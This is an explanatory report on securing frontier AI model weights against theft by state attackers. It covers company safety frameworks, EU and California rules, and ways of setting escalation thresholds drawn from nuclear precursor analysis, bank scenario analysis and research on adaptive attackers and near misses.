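At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most frameworks use "if-then" rules, which require the company to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability.

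The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models whose capabilities reach a threshold called "High". It describes types of control, such as threat modelling, layered defences, access restrictions and independent audits, but doesn't set a target RAND level or a maximum acceptable chance of theft. OpenAI had not yet defined adequate security for models that reach the higher "Critical" threshold, and committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

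The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend minimum security levels for the whole field. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

The SL4 recommendation is the clearest commitment on state attackers in the three companies' frameworks, but it applies only once a model can automate AI research. None of the three commits to SL5. Because a RAND level is a design target, an outsider would still need test results, such as a measured copying time, to know whether Google had reached it.

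| Developer | State attackers | Measurable indicator for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excludes targeted state operations from ASL-3 | None published for resistance to theft |
| OpenAI | Doesn't commit to stopping a particular class of state operation | None; depends on capability thresholds and types of control |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL4, meant for standard state operations, for the most advanced AI research capabilities | A RAND level, but no published test result |

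Other developers are no better at expressing risk in numbers. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published an evaluation of 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated limit on how probable a given harm may be.

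A company might decide that a state should have no more than a 10% chance of stealing its model weights within two years. It would then have to estimate that chance, and evidence about patching or past incidents would not be enough to do so. A company that promises only "appropriate" security can avoid making the estimate.

### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to making companies name the attackers they defend against. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define a "security goal" naming the attackers their defences are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the company expects.

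That list doesn't name states. A company could include them among the attackers it expects, and it would be hard to argue in good faith that a frontier developer shouldn't. But the Code initially leaves this judgement to the company. A March 2025 draft was more specific. It set RAND's SL3 as a minimum, which would not have covered states, and higher levels as a later aim.

Signatories must also report serious breaches, including theft of the weights, to the EU's AI Office. They must file the first report within five days of learning of the breach. Companies can't report thefts they don't notice, so the number of reports will be a poor measure of how often states succeed.

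California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't specify which attackers a company has to stop or how it should test its defences. A company could comply even if its framework explicitly excluded targeted state operations.

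The reporting rule in SB 53 is narrower than the EU's. Theft of the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a state copied a model and used it for research, the company wouldn't have to report the theft under that provision, even if it discovered the copying the same day.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

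Outside auditors could resolve part of the dispute over the RAND ratings, because a company can let them inspect systems that RAND's reviewers couldn't see. But an auditor who only confirms that Anthropic's ten controls exist would add little to what the company has already published. To learn something about how well the controls would resist state attackers, the auditor would have to attack them, for example with planted intrusions.

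None of the three sets of rules yet requires a developer to provide evidence that it could resist a top-tier state. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Rosen thinks the government also has to give developers classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The January standards are the next opportunity to make either change, but the auditors are due to be hired a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check.

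## How can escalation thresholds be set for an adversary rarely seen?

A company normally bases an escalation threshold on past incidents. Suppose a security team has records for 500 weeks, and criminals broke into a laptop in 40 of them. The team finds that a limit of 5% unpatched laptops would have given a warning before 30 of the 40 break-ins and a false alarm in 46 other weeks. A limit of 4% would have warned of more break-ins but caused more false alarms, and management can choose between the two.

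This method fails for thefts of model weights by top-tier states, because a developer has no known cases to compare. With no known thefts to detect, limits of 1%, 5% and 50% would differ only in their false alarms, and choosing the limit with the fewest would favor one that never goes off.

A team can set an alarm to go off whenever a security metric is unusually high, for example above the level it exceeds in only 5% of weeks. This produces two or three alarms a year, whether or not any state is interested in the company.

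*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to track important risks even if they can't yet measure them. Developers have to set a threshold for such a risk by judging how likely a theft is, how much harm it would do and how much a response would cost.

### The decision rule

A company should escalate when

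p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that a theft is under way, *L* is the loss that escalating would avert if so, and *C* is the cost of escalating. The trigger is therefore a probability of C / L.

Suppose that escalating means cutting the servers with the weights off from outside for a day while investigators search them, at a cost of $2 million. A theft would do $4 billion of harm, and the response would stop one theft in four, so it averts $1 billion on average if a theft is under way. The trigger is $2 million divided by $1 billion, or 0.2%. (All these figures are invented.)

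Suppose also that in an ordinary week there is a 0.1% chance, or odds of 1 to 999, that a state is stealing the weights. Monitoring then flags an odd login of a kind that is five times as likely during a theft as at other times (a likelihood ratio of 5). The odds rise to 5 to 999 and the probability to 0.5%. Responding would avert $5 million in losses on average and cost $2 million, so the company should escalate. A login with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise the probability to 0.15%, which is below the trigger.

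The trigger depends heavily on the estimated loss:

| Loss averted if a theft is under way | Trigger | Likelihood ratio needed to reach it from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 20 |
| $400 million | 0.5% | 5 |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 2 |
| $2 billion | 0.1% | 1, so no signal is needed |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | The ordinary risk is already five times the trigger |

The threshold therefore depends on whose losses the company counts. A developer might lose $100 million in sales if a state copied its model, while the harm to everyone else came to billions. If it counts only its own loss, it will ignore signals that the public would want it to act on. This is a good argument for letting a regulator set the threshold, or at least the loss estimate behind it. A company that couldn't survive a large loss should also escalate earlier than the rule indicates, because the rule gives one loss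 of $1 billion the same weight as 500 losses of $2 million.

The 0.1% is the weakest input, since nobody has the data to estimate it well. If the true figure were 0.01%, the login with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise the probability only to 0.05%, and the company shouldn't escalate. If it were 1%, the company should act even without a signal. The rule still narrows the disagreement, because managers only have to agree on whether the chance of a theft is above or below one in 500, not on an exact figure.

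### How many false alarms to expect

With a low trigger, nearly all alarms will be false. Suppose that in a single week a state is stealing from ten of 10,000 companies like the one in the example. The odd login appears at half of those ten and at 10% of the rest, which gives five real cases and 999 false ones. If all 1,004 companies escalate, they spend $2 billion and avert $5 billion in losses, so escalating is worthwhile even though it is unnecessary in 99.5% of cases.

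A single company would see this login in about one week in ten, spend about $10 million a year on responses, and probably never catch a thief. Someone who judged the threshold by that record would want to abolish it.

A cheap first check can avoid most of this cost. Suppose an analyst can examine each login for $20,000, and that this clears 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears one of the five real thefts:

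| | Escalate at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 1,004 | 104 |
| Real thefts among them | 5 | 4 |
| Total cost | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Loss averted | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Net benefit | $3.0 billion | $3.8 billion |

Checking an alert before shutting anything down is better here, but only if there is time. If a thief can copy the weights in 28 hours, a two-day check is too slow. Tight outflow limits therefore also help with false alarms, because they can stretch the copying to months and give the company time to check.

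### Triggers that don't require a visible attack

A careful intruder may cause no unusual logins, so some escalation thresholds should depend on things a company can observe without detecting the attacker. Three kinds of threshold are useful. Each needs a default action for when nobody can determine whether anything is wrong, which is the usual outcome when the suspect is a state.

| Trigger | Example threshold | Who is told | Default if doubt remains |
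|---|---|---|---|
| Broken limit or lost monitoring | A test file leaves faster than the outflow cap allows, or a server with the weights stops sending logs for four hours | Head of security within an hour, chief executive within a day | The server stays disconnected until the limit or the logging works again |
| More valuable model | A model passes a set score on a test of automating AI research | Chief executive and board, before anyone copies the weights to another site | The weights stay at the most secure site and no more staff get access |
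| Outside warning | An agency or another victim describes a method that would work on the company's systems | Head of security at once, chief executive within a day | After 72 hours, the company replaces the affected keys and isolates the affected machines |

Microsoft lacked a trigger of the first kind before hackers linked to China read US officials' email in 2023. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers' stolen signing key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no automatic alert for old keys, and the 2016 key still worked in May 2023.

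If Microsoft had required staff to report any overdue key to the head of security, the problem would have come up two years before the intrusion. A sensible default would have been to end the pause in key replacement after, say, 90 days unless a senior manager renewed it. These rules might not have prevented the intrusion, because the hackers might have stolen the replacement key too.

A more valuable model changes two parts of the decision rule. Suppose a new model raises the loss that a response would avert from $1 billion to $4 billion, and the weekly chance of a theft from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected benefit of a $2 million search of the servers rises from $1 million to $12 million, so the search becomes worth its cost even though monitoring has flagged nothing.

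This trigger should apply when a model is trained, because a threshold tied to product launches would miss a model that is never released. thezvi notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report described an unnamed model intended only for internal use. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5.

The 2023 intrusion also shows the value of outside warnings. The State Department's alert had given false positives before, and the activity could have been normal. The department rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, the day its custom alerts went off. Microsoft then found that the hackers had also got into 21 other organisations and 503 personal accounts.

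Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had used an ordinary method, such as stolen passwords. Between 21 and 24 June, the hackers entered six more State Department accounts. Microsoft gave the case its highest urgency only after 26 June, when it discovered that the hackers were using its signing key. Treating the warning as urgent from the start might have given the hackers less time, though Microsoft would still have had to work out which key to cancel.

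### Accident precursors in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also have to manage the risk of a disaster that almost never happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this by studying accident precursors, which are failures that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong. An expert committee recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse such events as they occurred, and the NRC set up its precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

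The programme starts from reports that plants are legally required to file. For each serious one, analysts take a computer model of the plant, enter what failed and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets fixed cut-offs:

- One in a million: the event is normally a precursor. (The bar is higher for some reactor shutdowns.)
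- One in 10,000: it is an important precursor.
- One in 1,000: it is a significant precursor, and the NRC includes it in its reports to Congress.

An event can therefore reach Congress even though it had a 99.9% chance of ending safely. The most recent one on the NRC's list was in 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 0.6%.

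In 2024, nuclear plants filed 165 reports. The NRC screened out 141, analysed the other 24 and ended the year with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection instead of a report. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of incidents would have weighted all 74 equally.

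An AI developer could score its own failures this way. Suppose a thief has to get past a login, a network barrier, a cap on outgoing data and a monitoring team, and has a 10% chance of getting past each. If the chances are independent, an attempt succeeds one time in 10,000. If the cap is broken, the chance rises to one in 1,000, and if monitoring is also down, to one in 100. The company could require a report to the board whenever the chance reaches one in 1,000, even if nobody has tried to steal anything.

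The method is particularly useful for failures that overlap. In an NRC example, a backup generator fails its monthly test, so it may not have worked since the last test. If the plant's other generator was out of service for five days that month, the plant may have had no working backup on those days. A developer that finds a gap in its logs should likewise check what else was broken at the time.

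The numbers would be much less reliable for a developer than for a nuclear plant. The NRC has decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. An attacker, unlike a faulty generator, may also wait to strike until a backup is under repair. The NRC itself leaves security-related reports out of the programme. A developer should therefore use its scores to rank its failures and decide who hears about them, and shouldn't present them as the true probability of theft.

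One company will also have few precursors to learn from. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly assesses the combined risk from all US plants rather than the risk from individual plants. AI developers could similarly pool their failure reports, though they would have to trust one another, or a regulator, with a list of their weak points.

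### Scenario analysis in banking

Banks have to prepare for rare losses, such as those from a rogue trader's secret bets. Under the Basel II rules, published in 2004 by an international committee of bank supervisors, banks that used their own models for such losses had to hold enough capital to cover all but the worst year in a thousand. Because no bank has a thousand years of records, the rules required them to supplement their own loss data with other banks' losses and scenarios from experts.

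In a typical scenario exercise, specialists describe step by step how a loss could occur, then estimate how often it might happen and how much it would cost. An AI developer could do the same for theft of its model weights by a state that recruits an engineer. The specialists might assume that only five people can access the weights without a second person, that copying takes 100 days and that analysts review each engineer's access every month. They might then estimate one successful theft every 50 years.

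The assumptions behind the estimate are more useful for setting thresholds than the estimate itself, because the company can check each one without knowing what a state is planning. If the number of people with access rises from five to 20, or the monthly reviews stop, the one-in-50-years figure no longer applies and the matter should go to whoever accepted that figure.

The estimates are hard to verify. The Basel Committee later replaced banks' own models of these losses with a standard formula, partly because the models were complex and their results were hard to compare. Banks could check their scenarios against large losses that other banks had disclosed, but developers have no public record of successful thefts by top-tier states.

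### Attackers who adapt

A theft of model weights differs from a reactor accident or most bank losses because the attacker can study the defences before acting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that this undermines any method that assigns fixed probabilities to attacks. The paper criticises a formula then used for terrorism, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. The decision rule for escalation has the same weakness if a company never revises its probabilities.

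In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a fixed-probability analysis would lead the defender to defend only against B.

But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if it won't, the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. The defender's estimates were correct but did not account for what the attacker could learn.

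Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox give these hypothetical success rates for two types of attack:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and its overall rate is low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts with it. A defender who sees only the last row will think A is more dangerous. If the defender blocks A, the elite attackers will move to B and succeed more often than before. A developer that bases its thresholds on recorded break-ins, most of them by criminals, could make the same mistake.

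An attacker who learns a threshold can also stay below it. If an alarm goes off when an account copies more than 10 gigabytes in a day, a patient attacker can copy 9 gigabytes a day and have about a terabyte after 111 days. The company can make this harder by keeping the exact limit secret, varying it at random and adding a second limit on the total over several months.

According to Brown and Cox, Ezell and colleagues take the opposing view that every probability, whether it concerns a terrorist or a machine, depends on what the estimator knows. Analysts can try to allow for what the attacker knows. Brown and Cox reply that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

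They recommend choosing the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case. In the escalation example, suppose the ordinary weekly chance of a theft could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. After a signal with a likelihood ratio of 5, that chance could be as high as 4.8%. Responding could then avert up to $48 million in expected losses and would cost only $2 million, so the company should respond.

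When the range is wide, this approach favors responding every week, because even without a signal, a 1% chance of averting a $1 billion loss is worth $10 million. The company would then need either a narrower range or a cheaper response.

### How thresholds fail in use

Staff stop taking alarms seriously if there are too many of them. Suppose a team can properly investigate 20 alerts a week and receives 20 good ones. Management then adds a trigger that produces 80 weak alerts a week. If the analysts can't tell the two kinds apart and pick 20 at random, they will investigate only about four of the good ones, and the company will be less likely to discover a theft than it was before.

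Long periods of alert also wear security teams out. In July 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) warned that extended pressure could lead to burnout, which could make unsafe behaviour and errors more common.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a close call. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

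In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses felt safer and made riskier choices than those who didn't, without necessarily thinking failure was less likely. A security team that finds an intruder one step away from the weights could react the same way and conclude that its defences work.

How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. A precursor score encourages the second interpretation by showing that one more failure would have let the intruder take the weights, rather than just that the intruder was stopped.

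A company can rewrite a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to loosen their rules, and that nobody would adopt strict rules if they could never be loosened. But the bar for loosening them should be much higher when a decision is pending, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the threshold shouldn't count.

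There is some evidence that commitments do weaken. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study of 12 companies, compared successive versions of some of the documents:

- xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In August, it wrote that it "may" do so.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped both the example and the dates.
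- Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own, but published a long explanation.

These changes make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold. They don't prove that the companies became less careful, because public wording may differ from internal practice. The same study scored five of the 12 companies at 10% or less for their escalation procedures.

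Thresholds can also become stricter. The NRC (1999) aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year and later lowered the target to zero.

A developer can make it harder to revise thresholds for convenience by ruling that a change never applies to the event that prompted it. If a model crosses a threshold on Monday, the developer must follow the old rule for that model, even if the board adopts a new one on Tuesday. The developer can also publish each change with its reasons and require approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release.

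### Acting on capability alone

Some people would prepare for whatever a top-tier state is able to do, without relying on signals. A state's intentions are hidden and can change within days, while constructing secure buildings and vetting staff take years. A developer that waits for evidence of an attack may get it only after the weights have been stolen, if at all. The SL5 draft follows this logic by asking companies to start now on the defences that take longest to build.

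The main objection is that a state's capability never goes away, so it would justify a permanent alarm. In the original example, repeating the $2 million response every week would cost $104 million a year and avert about $52 million in losses. It would also exhaust the staff, and nobody could tell a dangerous week from an ordinary one. The NCSC's *Actions to take when the cyber threat is heightened* describes heightened alert as a temporary boost and advises organisations to balance the threat against the cost of the defences.

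The objection is convincing for emergency measures but much weaker for permanent ones. Suppose an isolated network costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $4 billion theft from 5% to 3%. It prevents an average of $80 million in losses a year, and it doesn't require anyone to stay on alert. The adversary's capability is a good enough reason to build such a network, but a shutdown or a search of every server should depend on a trigger.

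Some emergency measures may be worth keeping. Business Wales' *Avoiding staff burnout during extended cyber threat* summarises NCSC advice that divides a crisis into an acute phase, when an organisation strengthens its defences, and a longer phase, when it maintains them. It warns that the threat may fall again but probably won't return to its old level. Every alert should therefore have an end date, by which a named manager must decide which measures to make permanent and which to stop.
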